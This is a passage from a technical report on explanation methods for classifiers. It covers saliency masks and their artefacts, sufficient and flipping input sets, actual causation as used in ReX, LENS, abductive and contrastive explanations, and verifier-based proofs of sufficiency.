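A mask can satisfy the basic objective by lowering the score in any way, not only by removing evidence. When Fong and Vedaldi ran it without their safeguards, the masks often exploited artefacts, which are patterns that trigger odd behaviour in the network. On a picture of a cup, the mask added swirls along the rim. On a picture of a pole against the sky, it left the pole unchanged and added sharp shapes to the sky. Both pictures lost their correct label. A tester who trusted the second mask would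 conclude that the network had used the sky to recognise the pole.

The changes can also be too faint to see. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) shows a picture of a tabby cat that looks almost the same after masking, although the classifier no longer recognises the cat. A program makes such a mask much as it would make an adversarial example, by using the gradient to adjust thousands of values until the output changes.

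The preservation game has the same weakness. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) shows an unsmoothed mask that was supposed to keep the important parts of a barn but instead formed an artificial barn, which the classifier labeled a barn.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) points out that artefacts may be relevant to how a network makes decisions. Fong and Vedaldi agree that artefacts are informative, but want to describe how the network behaves on ordinary pictures. The shapes in the sky are a discovery for someone studying attacks, but they don't show what in the original photograph supported the label, because they weren't in it.

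#### Filtering the gradient

Blurring, shifting and smoothing make artefacts harder to produce, but they also prevent the mask from showing fine evidence, such as tiny lesions in a picture of an eye. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* introduces a method called FGVis that lets every pixel vary separately and restricts the network's response instead. A neuron may respond to the masked image only as strongly as it did to the original, and in the same direction. If h(x) is its activation on the original and h(e) its activation on the masked image, then

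0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) when h(x) is positive or zero, and h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 otherwise.

Suppose a neuron that detects an edge had an activation of 2.0 on the original picture. If the masked image raises it to 2.3, the program blocks the gradient through that neuron, so the optimisation can't use it to strengthen an edge that wasn't there. The network still computes its output as usual. This filter discourages activations above their original values but doesn't strictly prevent them, and it requires access to the network's internals.

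The researchers tested the filter by searching for evidence of a class that wasn't in the picture. They took 1,000 pictures that the network had classified with near certainty, started from a blank grey image, and had the program reveal pixels to raise the score for the least likely class. Without the filter, the program succeeded on every picture with all four networks. In one case, a network assigned a probability of 1 to "limousine" based on pixels from a picture of a lizard. With the filter, the program succeeded on two pictures with one network and on none with the other three.

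This is strong evidence against invented objects, although the test ran in only one direction. A deletion mask has to lower a score, and it might do that by breaking up real edges in a way the network has never seen, without making any neuron respond more strongly.

#### Telling removal from drawing

A tester should start by looking at the edited picture and its new label. If the label changes from "Pomeranian" to "tennis ball" and the ball is still visible, a plausible explanation is that the edit removed the evidence for the dog. If the new label names something nobody can see in the picture, there is reason to doubt that explanation.

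Kolek and colleagues propose a hallucination score that automates part of this. It counts the edges that appear in the masked picture but not in the original, then divides by the number of edges in the original. On 500 pictures, unsmoothed masks had extremely high scores and smooth masks scored almost zero. Their own method, ShearletX, masks a representation of the picture built from edges and textures. It produced few new edges while keeping finer detail, but took about five times as long as a smooth mask. The score can't detect changes too faint for the edge detector, so it would probably miss the mask on the tabby cat.

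Changing the mask slightly is a better check for faint patterns, because an artefact usually depends on exact values. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their finished masks, cut them into on-or-off regions and used them to replace parts of 5,000 pictures with a constant colour, noise or blur. The class scores fell quickly with all three, although the researchers had used only blur to find the masks. A mask that works by adding swirls to the picture should fail this test. Failure doesn't prove that a mask is an artefact, though, because a correct mask that covers a few scattered pixels might also fail.

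The absent-class test is useful for checking a whole procedure before relying on it. If a program can find "evidence" for a limousine in a picture of a lizard, we should put little trust in its evidence for the lizard. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* defends smoothing on similar grounds, reporting that smoothness penalties and low-resolution masks considerably improve soundness, which roughly means that masks can't provide convincing evidence for the wrong classes.

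A separate experiment can also test what an explanation implies. FGVis kept the yellow in pictures of school buses but often lost the colour of minivans, which suggested that colour mattered more for the buses. Swapping the colour channels of complete pictures left only 8.3% of the school buses with their correct label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. The test included only 42 buses and 21 minivans, but it used no mask that could have created the effect.

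### Removing a value or changing it

Deleting "great" from "The movie was great" shows what a classifier predicts without that word. *MindCraft* (2025) instead replaces "great" with "terrible", which turns the rating negative. The edited sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which is a realistic input close to the original that gets a different prediction.

The term "counterfactual explanation" can confuse readers because Vermeire and Martens also use it for the segments they remove. Removal is used to find which parts of this input the prediction depended on, compared with the chosen replacement value, and a counterfactual change to find what would have to be different to get another prediction.

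The lender's model from earlier shows how much the answer can depend on the replacement values. It approves a loan when 0.4 + 0.01 × age − 0.1 × missed payments is at least 0.5. A 40-year-old with four missed payments scores 0.4 and doesn't get the loan. The average applicant is 42 and has also missed four payments, so replacing the payment record with the average changes nothing. Replacing the age, or both columns, raises the score only to 0.42, so no flipping set exists with this replacement. But with three missed payments, the applicant would have scored 0.5 and got the loan, which is what most rejected applicants would want to know.

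Logicians' definitions are closer to the second question. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a subset-minimal set of features that can change the prediction if their values change. The tester may choose any allowed values, so the payment record qualifies here even though removing it did not change the prediction. In practice, the paper also uses a removal test on larger units, looking for small sets of concepts whose erasure changes an image classifier's prediction.

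Replacing a word can also mislead, because it adds evidence as well as removing some. Changing "movie" to "disaster" might turn "The movie was great" negative even if "movie" had contributed nothing to the original rating. Removing "movie" would show that it had contributed nothing. But removal can't show that a filter let an email through because the word "free" was missing. A tester has to insert the word to check that.

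Some methods combine finding the important inputs with changing them. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (2020) uses a language model to replace the most influential words until the predicted class changes. Because replacing words may never change the class, it also has versions that delete or insert words. For medical images, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) first uses masks to find the pixels that matter to the classification, then uses those pixels to build a realistic changed image.

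A counterfactual has to change the prediction, read naturally and stay close to the original, and these goals can conflict. *Macro* (2026) trains a language model to write counterfactuals in several languages. Without the training reward for changing the prediction, the model's edits changed it less often in every language but were slightly smaller in most.

In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025), researchers told a language model to replace only the marked key words so that they could count how often the decision changed. The model occasionally replaced other words too, even with randomness turned off. When a language model makes the edits, testers should therefore compare each edited text with the original before attributing a changed decision to the marked words.

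## Finding inputs that pass both tests

A sufficient set can omit other evidence that would have produced the same prediction on its own, and a flipping set can omit other inputs that the prediction needed. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* illustrates the difference with a photograph of seals. It defines the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification by itself, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. The sufficient region for the seals was a small patch with parts of one animal's face, including the whiskers. The classifier was more than 90% confident that the patch showed a seal, though a person would have had trouble recognising it. The destroying region was much larger, presumably because the classifier could recognise any seal left in the picture.

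Someone who saw only the small patch might think the classifier used one seal and ignored the others. A flipping set can mislead in the opposite way. In the spam filter that requires both words, removing "free" changes the verdict, but the filter wouldn't flag an email containing "free" without "prize".

To avoid both mistakes, a tester can look for one set of inputs that preserves the prediction when everything else is removed and changes it when the set is removed. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* calls such a set a complete explanation if no smaller part of it also passes both tests. Checking a candidate takes two runs of the model, one with only the set kept and one with only the set removed.

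| Model | Smallest sufficient sets | Smallest flipping sets | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word filter | {free}, {prize} | {free, prize} | {free, prize} |
| Both-words filter | {free, prize} | {free}, {prize} | {free, prize} |
| Sentiment classifier | {good} | {not}, {bad} | {good, not, bad} |

The complete set includes the redundant word that a smallest sufficient set leaves out in the either-word filter, and the partner word that a smallest flipping set leaves out in the both-words filter. Both filters therefore have the same complete set, so it doesn't show whether one word was enough or both were needed. A tester who reports a complete set should also report the smaller sufficient and flipping sets inside it.

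In the sentiment classifier, only the whole review passes both tests. Keeping only "good" preserves the positive rating, but removing it does too, so "good" fails the removal test. Every pair of words also fails at least one test. Whenever the blank input gets a different prediction, the whole input passes both tests and is therefore a complete set, but the tester may learn nothing from that set.

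### Training a network to draw the mask

Fong and Vedaldi's masks play either the deletion game or the preservation game. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* combines the two. For an image X, a class c and a mask M, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it, the aim is to minimise

λ₁TV(M) + λ₂AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(X, M)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(X, 1 − M))^λ₄.

Here f_c is the model's probability for the class and Φ applies the mask. TV(M) is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours smooth masks. AV(M) is the average mask value, so it favours small masks. The logarithm rewards masks whose kept region gives the class a high probability. The last term inverts the mask and penalises any probability the class still gets from the rest of the picture.

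The exponent λ₄ was 0.3 in the main experiment, so lowering that probability still reduces the term noticeably when the probability is already low. Lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the term (before multiplying by λ₃) from about 0.25 to 0.13. With an exponent of 1, the same change would reduce the term by only 0.009.

The researchers trained a second network on 250,000 images to draw the masks, instead of solving this problem anew for each image. The network can process more than a hundred images per second. At first, it marked the most prominent object, whatever class it was supposed to explain. The researchers therefore gave it a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, rewarded it only for leaving the mask empty.

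They also varied what replaced the removed pixels, because any fixed choice can add evidence. For instance, filling a gap with green may suggest grass and so make "giraffe" more likely. They used a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half.

The masks are sharp and often follow the outline of the object. That doesn't prove the classifier used the whole object, because the mask-drawing network was built on a separate image classifier and may have learned what seals generally look like. The mask is only a prediction, so the tester still has to run the original classifier on the kept region and on the rest of the image.

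### Actual causation

Several methods for finding sufficient and flipping sets build on the theory of actual causation, which deals with what caused one particular event. The theory was designed partly to repair the but-for test, which fails to count Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle breaking because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

Halpern modifies an earlier definition, developed with Pearl, to deal with such cases. The modified definition lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we imagine the change. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, because Suzy's had already broken it. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. No actual fact we could hold fixed would make the bottle's breaking depend on Billy's throw.

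The formal version uses a causal model M, which consists of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. A context u gives the outside facts that determine the variables' actual values. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2:** For some set W of variables with actual values w, and some other value x′, changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
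- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X can be a group of variables, and AC3 excludes irrelevant ones. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

For the spam filters, holding "prize" at its actual value means leaving it in the email. Removing "free" then changes the verdict of the both-words filter but not of the either-word filter. The same is true with the words swapped, so each word is a cause in the both-words filter, while only the pair is a cause in the either-word filter.

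The two earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, let us set other variables to values they didn't actually have. We could imagine the email without "prize", and removing "free" would then change the prediction. The same works with the words swapped, so each word would count as a cause by itself. Halpern grants that this may be an advantage of the older versions, but says the modified one separates cases in which either event was enough from cases in which both were needed. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and judges them by how well they handle examples.

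#### From pixels to causes

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to images using a model with only two levels. The lower level has one variable per pixel, which is 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if it takes a replacement value. The upper level has one variable, O, which is 1 if the classifier gives its original class and 0 otherwise. The classifier serves as the equation for O, so the tester doesn't need access to its internals.

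The pixel variables don't affect one another in this model. Chockler and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that neighbouring pixels are correlated because photographs show real objects, but don't cause one another's values, since covering one part of a photograph doesn't alter the rest. They add that the assumption may fail for models designed to work with causes or higher-level concepts.

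With only two levels, holding other pixels at their actual values means leaving them alone, so AC2 reduces to the but-for test for a group of pixels. The actual causes of the original class are then exactly the subset-minimal flipping sets. The same definition covers the sufficiency test if we start from a blank image. The outcome to explain is then that the classifier does not give the original class, and the groups of pixels we would have to switch on to change that are the subset-minimal sufficient sets.

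The two-level model has nothing between the pixels and the class, so it can't represent an intermediate event like Suzy's rock hitting the bottle. Like any removal test on the input, it can't be used to distinguish a feature the network used from one it would have used as a backup.

### Responsibility and the ReX algorithm

Chockler and colleagues give each pixel a degree of responsibility and use it to decide which pixels to try first. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest subset-minimal sufficient set that contains it, or 0 if no such set does. "Free" and "prize" each have a responsibility of 1 in the either-word filter, because each is enough alone, and 1/2 in the both-words filter. In the sentiment classifier, "good" has a responsibility of 1, while "not" and "bad" have 1/2 each.

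Unlike Shapley values, responsibility therefore distinguishes the two spam filters and picks out "good". However, it measures only sufficiency, so it ranks "good" first even though removing "good" alone doesn't change the prediction.

Computing responsibility exactly is intractable for an image, so the researchers' program, ReX, which Kelly and colleagues also used to compare 15 classifiers, approximates it with rectangles:

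1. Split the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of the rectangles, with the others masked. This takes 14 runs, since the result for the full image is already known.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest combination that includes it and preserves the class. If the two rectangles on the left are enough only together, each gets 1/2.
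4. Split the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. If the combination has several members, leave the others visible while splitting one of them.
5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four parts have the same responsibility.
6. Repeat the process from 20 random starting splits, share each rectangle's responsibility among its pixels, and combine the results into one ranking.
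7. Add pixels to a masked image in the order of the ranking until the original class returns.

Repetition matters because one unlucky split can cut through the important part of the picture. For a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of its middle, a single pass gave only a crude map. More passes produced two peaks, one on each side of the person, with the stronger one around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone was enough for the model to predict "bus", while the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one.

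ReX can miss evidence when a prediction depends on small details scattered among irrelevant pixels. It assumes that the most responsible pixels lie in the most responsible rectangles, and by default it explores only the smallest successful combination. The last step never removes pixels it has added, so the final set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary ones.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other ways of ranking pixels, using the same final step to turn each ranking into a sufficient set. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the sets averaged 3.3% of the image with ReX, 6.5% with LIME and 4.9% with Grad-CAM, which ranks areas by gradients in a late layer of the network. On a vision transformer, the averages were 16.9% with ReX, 22.5% with LIME and 62.8% with Grad-CAM. Transformers can lose their robustness to missing patches when a tester masks pixels instead of dropping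 tokens, so masking may explain part of the increase over ResNet-50.

### Adding and removing pixels in the same order

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* extends ReX to look for a set of pixels that passes both tests. The program goes through the ranked pixels in order, adding each one to a blank image and removing it from the original. It stops when the model assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and a different class to the second. The tester sets the required confidence as a fraction of the model's confidence on the full original image.

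For "good, not bad", the order of responsibility puts "good" first, and suppose that "not" comes next:

| Words moved so far | Rating of these words | Rating of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| good | positive | positive |
| good, not | negative | negative |
| good, not, bad | positive | negative |

The moved words pass the first test after one step, fail it after two and pass it again after three. A program that recorded when the words first passed each test, without checking that they passed both tests at the same step, would wrongly report {good, not}.

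The researchers ran the program on ResNet-50, MobileNet and a Swin transformer, with three collections of photographs. Sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, they averaged about 5% on ResNet-50 but 61% on the Swin transformer.

A small sufficient set can keep the label with very low confidence. ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. The sufficient set alone got the same label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. The set that passed both tests got it with a confidence of 0.757, and the network labelled the rest of the picture "toilet seat".

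The new label is also informative. When the program removed the area around a colobus monkey's muzzle, the label changed to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The rest of the picture still contained enough evidence for a monkey, so the model seems to have used the muzzle to identify which kind. MobileNet wrongly labelled another picture "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, then labelled the remainder "moped", which suggests that the original label had little to do with the main content of the picture.

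The researchers also measured how many pixels it takes to match the original confidence to four decimal places. On average, this took about 53% of the image with ReX, 54% with LIME and 59% with Grad-CAM. Not all of these pixels were evidence for the class. The washbasin's complete set, for example, already gave a higher confidence than the full photograph, so the program had to add pixels that lowered it and ended up with 82% of the image. The three averages are probably so close because they depend more on matching an exact confidence than on which pixels the program adds first.

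In another photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet-50, a widely used network, to predict "ladybug". Restoring a few more pixels changed the label to "adolescent newt", and restoring the full photograph changed it back to "ladybug". This is the same reversal as in "good, not bad". The paper gives the number of extra pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another, but either is a tiny part of the image.

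### When the two kinds of set must overlap

In a monotonic model, every sufficient set shares at least one unit with every flipping set. The ladybug example shows that image classifiers aren't always monotonic. But a weaker condition is enough, because only the behavior of one particular set matters, not that of the whole model.

A set is robustly sufficient if it preserves the prediction no matter which other units the tester restores. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* proves that such a set overlaps with every flipping set, in any model. The argument is the same as for monotonic models. If a flipping set shared no unit with the robustly sufficient set, removing the flipping set would leave the whole robustly sufficient set in place, so the prediction could not change.

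In the sentiment classifier, {good} can have no words in common with the flipping sets {not} and {bad} because it is not robustly sufficient. The set {not, bad} is robustly sufficient, because the only other word is "good" and restoring it leaves the rating positive. As the proof requires, {not, bad} overlaps with both flipping sets. Methods based on formal logic use this relationship to compute one kind of set from the other.

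Checking robustness completely would mean running the model with every combination of the other units. A tester can look for failures with fewer runs by restoring random groups of those units. If the label changes in any run, as it did with the ladybug, the set isn't robust. Even if the label stays the same in a hundred runs, an untested combination could still change it.

### Weighing one test against the other

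A set may come close to passing both tests without fully passing either. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* measures how close with two distances. In the notation used earlier, where v(S) is the score when only the units in S keep their values, they are

Δ_suf(S) = |v(D) − v(S)| and Δ_nec(S) = |v(D∖S) − v(∅)|.

The first is small when the kept set nearly reproduces the original score. The second is small when removing the set brings the score close to the baseline v(∅), the model's average output when every unit has a replacement value. The method then looks for a set of limited size that minimises

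α Δ_suf(S) + (1 − α) Δ_nec(S).

The tester chooses α between 0 and 1. Only sufficiency counts at 1, and only necessity counts at 0.

Suppose the tester may name only one word. In the either-word filter, {free} has a Δ_suf of 0. Its Δ_nec is 0.8, because "prize" alone keeps the score at 0.9 after "free" is removed. In the both-words filter, the two values are swapped. With α = 0.5, the weighted sum for {free} is 0.4 in both filters. With α = 0.9, it is 0.08 in the either-word filter and 0.72 in the both-words filter.

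A low total limits both Δ_suf and Δ_nec, but one of the limits is weak when α is close to 0 or 1. If the total is ε, then Δ_suf is at most ε/α and Δ_nec is at most ε/(1 − α). With a total of 0.05 and α = 0.9, the kept set's score is within about 0.06 of the original, but the score after removal could be as far as 0.5 from the baseline.

Changing α can also change which units the method selects. In an experiment with a model that predicts income from ten facts about each person, researchers varied α while limiting the set to three, six or nine facts, and the selected facts changed considerably. Such an explanation should therefore state its α and its size limit.

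#### The size bound

The same paper proves a limit on how large a combined set has to be, under three assumptions. First, the score stays within ε of the original whichever units the tester adds to a sufficient set S. Second, the score stays within ε of the baseline when the tester removes a necessary set N along with any other units. Third, ε is less than half the distance between the original score and the baseline.

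S and N must then overlap. If they didn't, removing N would leave the score within ε of both the original and the baseline, which is impossible because those two scores are more than 2ε apart.

The union of S and N passes both tests, because each set still passes its own test when units are added. S and N overlap, so their union has fewer than |S| + |N| units, but at least as many as the larger set.

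These assumptions matter for the review "good, not bad". The union of {good} and {not} has two words but fails the sufficiency test, since "good, not" scores 0.1. Neither set keeps its property when words are added, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem does apply to {not, bad} and {good, not}. Their union is the whole three-word review, which is within the bound of fewer than four words.

#### Brain scans and smiles

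The researchers tested the method on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the examples they show, sufficient sets marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set covered only the left. The necessary sets included at least part of every area, and the sets that balanced the two aims looked almost the same as the necessary ones. A radiologist checking whether the network had missed any bleeding would learn much more from the necessary set.

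Necessity here means that removing the inputs brings the score close to its baseline, whether or not the verdict flips. The network's output for the average scan was about 0.64. If the threshold for reporting bleeding is 0.5, replacing the whole scan with that average doesn't change the verdict, so no flipping set exists. A fall towards 0.64 can still show which areas raised the score above its baseline. In other cases, necessity is stricter than flipping. With a baseline of 0.1, for example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 flips the verdict but leaves the score far from the baseline.

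On 20 of these scans, several standard methods found sets that were close to sufficient, but only the methods trained for necessity found necessary sets. The comparison favours the new methods because the researchers scored every method on the quantity that the new ones minimise. It still shows that a region's high ranking in a standard heat map is weak evidence that the prediction depended on that region.

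A second experiment used a network that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The sufficient sets covered just the mouth. To test necessity, the researchers removed the mouth and had a generative model fill the gap to match the rest of the face. The generative model kept drawing smiles, which the network detected. When they also removed the dimples and the eyes, about half of the new faces had no smile.

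The researchers conclude that the larger set gives a more complete picture of what matters. But the generative model could restore the smile from the eyes and dimples, so the network may have used only the mouth each time. The experiment shows that the eyes and dimples carry information about the smile. To find out whether the network uses them, a tester would need a replacement that doesn't restore the smile.

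### Precision and recall for explanations

Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity as proportions over many runs of the model. Take a condition c, such as "the email contains 'free'", and an output y, such as "spam". Then

- the probability of sufficiency is P(y | c), the share of runs meeting the condition that give the output
- the probability of necessity is P(c | y), the share of runs giving the output that meet the condition.

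They compare these to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags.

Suppose a tester runs each spam filter once on every combination of "free" and "prize" being present or absent. The either-word filter returns spam on both runs with "free", so the probability of sufficiency for "free" is 1. It returns spam on three runs, two of which contain "free", so the probability of necessity is 2/3. The both-words filter returns spam on only one of the two runs with "free", so sufficiency is 1/2. That is the only run on which it returns spam, so necessity is 1.

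A flipping test checks whether removing a unit is enough to change the output. Recall measures what share of the inputs with that output an explanation covers. In the either-word filter, "free" alone covers two-thirds of these inputs, and "free or prize" covers all of them.

The LENS procedure works through the possible conditions from the simplest up. It keeps those whose probability of sufficiency passes a threshold and skips any that merely add to one it has already kept. It then reports the share of the output that the kept conditions cover together. Raising the threshold makes each kept condition more reliable but reduces that share.

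Because LENS checks every candidate, it doesn't miss a set that passes. On 100 loan applications with a threshold of 0.9, its sets always reached the threshold, while Anchors, an earlier method that samples candidates, fell short on 14%. But the number of candidates doubles with each additional unit, so for emails the researchers grouped the text into about ten parts, such as the sender, the subject and the first sentence. They warn that images would need substantial simplification first. An explanation that names the subject line can't show which of its words mattered, though the researchers think little is lost, because people can't use very long explanations.

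#### Two words that each pass both tests

Watson and colleagues also applied LENS to short film reviews. A classifier wrongly rated "read book forget movie" as positive. To remove a word, they replaced it with "plate", because the classifier rated the usual token for unknown words as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" together was enough for the positive rating, and replacing any one of them in the full text made it negative. This is the same pattern as in the both-words filter, apart from the irrelevant word "book".

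The model rated the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. Keeping either "choose" or "even" and replacing every other word left the rating negative, but replacing just one of those two words in the full text made it positive. Each word therefore passes both tests by itself, so two sets with no words in common both pass.

In a monotonic model, any two complete sets must overlap, so "choose" and "even" couldn't both be complete. Here, removing "choose" changes the negative rating, although "even" remains and is enough on its own to produce that rating. Some of the other words must therefore cancel the effect of "even". Reporting "choose" as the complete explanation would be correct by definition, but it would hide that "even" is also complete and that the rating is unstable.

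### From single inputs to regions

All the sets so far explain one input at a time. In *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) look for a region A of possible inputs and a range B of outputs such that inputs inside A give outputs in B and inputs outside A don't. For a lender, A might be a range of incomes and debts, and B an approval probability above 0.8.

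The method scores a pair of regions, A for inputs and B for outputs, by multiplying two proportions: the share of sampled inputs inside A whose output falls in B, and the share of sampled inputs outside A whose output falls outside B. A perfect pair scores 1. The boundary of A is a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse when there are two features. The method also learns which columns of the table to use. It fills the unused columns with values from other records, which is a form of marginal sampling.

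A network's true decision region would score 1 automatically, but its shape is usually too complicated to describe. The aim is a simple region that comes close. Chen and colleagues compared their method with 17 others on new records from four datasets:

| Dataset | Chen and colleagues | Best other method | LENS, converted to regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.250 |
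| Late loan repayments | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.454 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.467 |
| Credit risk | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.507 |

The low scores in the last column are weak evidence against LENS, because it is meant to find sets of features that explain a single prediction, not ranges that hold for all inputs. To score it, the researchers had to turn each set into a box by choosing a range around the average value of each feature. On the mushroom data, 51.9% of the inputs inside the box gave the target output, and so did 51.8% of those outside, so knowing whether an input was in the box was almost no help in predicting the model's output.

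The comparison with methods that learn rules is fairer, because a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments" already describes a region. The new method scored highest on all four datasets, but only narrowly on mushrooms and credit risk. Unlike most of the others, it also trains directly on a version of the score.

Unlike a complete set, a region can show a lender which kinds of applicant the model approves, and the lender can compare regions before and after retraining to see whether this has changed. But a rejected applicant outside the region still doesn't know which entries in the application were responsible, and would need a test on that one record.

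## Proving that a set of inputs is enough

A removal test on one record shows only what the model predicts with the replacement values the tester chose. The lender's model from earlier approves a loan when 0.4 + 0.01 × age − 0.1 × missed payments is at least 0.5. For the 40-year-old with no missed payments, age alone passed the sufficiency test when the tester replaced the payment record with zero. But the model rejected the 40-year-old with four missed payments, so an age of 40 doesn't guarantee approval.

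The payment record failed the same test, because an age of zero brought the score down to 0.4. But if applicants must be at least 18, the lowest possible score with a clean record is 0.58, so a clean record guarantees approval. A tester can make a claim like this only after stating which values are possible.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Let x be the original input and z any permitted input. Let (x_S; z_{D∖S}) be the input that takes the units in S from x and all the others from z, and let f be the predicted class. The two stronger claims are

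- S is enough for every value of the other units: for all z, f(x_S; z_{D∖S}) = f(x)
- changing S alone can alter the prediction: for some z, f(z_S; x_{D∖S}) ≠ f(x).

A subset-minimal set that meets the first condition is an abductive explanation, which some papers call a sufficient reason or a prime implicant. The subset-minimal sets that meet the second are the contrastive explanations described earlier. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) treats abductive explanations as answers to "why this prediction?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "why not another one?". For the loan applicant, the payment record is the only explanation of either kind, because no permitted age changes the decision.

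If the prediction flips when S is replaced with permitted values, that single run proves that changing S can change the prediction. Proving that S is enough to keep the prediction requires showing that it holds for every permitted value of the other units, and runs can't test them all when there are infinitely many. Xing and Lagniez (2026) point out in *MiSS* that a tester who can only query the model therefore can't prove that S is enough. The tester needs access to the model's internal calculations or has to settle for a weaker claim.

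### Why the two kinds of set must meet

If S is enough whatever values the other units take, it shares at least one unit with every contrastive explanation, for the same reason that a robustly sufficient set overlaps with every flipping set. Conversely, any set that shares a unit with every contrastive explanation is enough in this sense.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one unit from each of them. It is minimal if removing any unit would stop it from being a hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. The result follows from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing system faults.

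For the three small models from the start of the report, suppose that each word can only be present or absent:

| Model | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Either-word filter | {free}, {prize} | {free, prize} |
| Both-words filter | {free, prize} | {free}, {prize} |
| Sentiment classifier | {not, bad} | {not}, {bad} |

In the either-word filter, a set that shares a word with both {free} and {prize} must contain both words, so the one contrastive explanation is {free, prize}. The smallest sets that share a word with {free, prize} are {free} and {prize}, which are the two abductive explanations. The both-words filter swaps these, so {free, prize} is the one abductive explanation, and {free} and {prize} are the two contrastive explanations.

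The sentiment classifier is no longer a problem, because the set {good}, which overlapped with neither flipping set, isn't an abductive explanation. The rating turns negative when "not" is present and "bad" is absent.

The duality can expose mistakes. Ignatiev and colleagues give an example of a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read a post. The person skips long posts and reads short ones if they start a new thread or have a known author. For a short post by a known author in a new thread, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. If it were, changing the thread alone would change the prediction, but the person would still read a short follow-up by a known author. The contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}, so {short, known author} must also be an abductive explanation.

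The duality is useful for listing explanations, because a program that has found every set of one kind can work out every set of the other without running the model again. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the duality still holds when inputs must stay within a chosen distance of the original.

### Remove-and-verify

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the usual approach, which is to compute limits on the output. The simplest way is to work through the network layer by layer, computing the range of each value from the ranges in the layer before. Suppose a and b lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the results. The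 true output is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. A program that tracks only ranges finds that a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2, and concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4. It therefore cannot prove that the output is always above −3, although this is true.

Better verifiers track how each value depends on the original inputs, which gives exact limits in this example. When the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the range into parts and checks each one separately. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). A complete verifier continues until it has a definite answer, which can take exponential time, while an incomplete one is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

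Most methods for finding provably sufficient sets in neural networks use a verifier in a loop:

1. Fix every input at its original value.
2. Free the next input on a list, so that it can take any permitted value along with the inputs already freed.
3. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same for all these values.
4. If it does, leave the input free. If it doesn't, or the verifier can't tell, fix the input again.
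5. Stop after trying every input once, and report the inputs that are still fixed.

The loop resembles backward selection, but it also proves that the inputs it keeps guarantee the prediction. One pass is enough because fixing more inputs can never break a guarantee, so an input that the verifier couldn't free early on can't become free later, when fewer inputs are fixed. The reported set is therefore subset-minimal if the verifier always gave a definite answer. A timeout can leave an unnecessary input in the set, but the set still guarantees the prediction.

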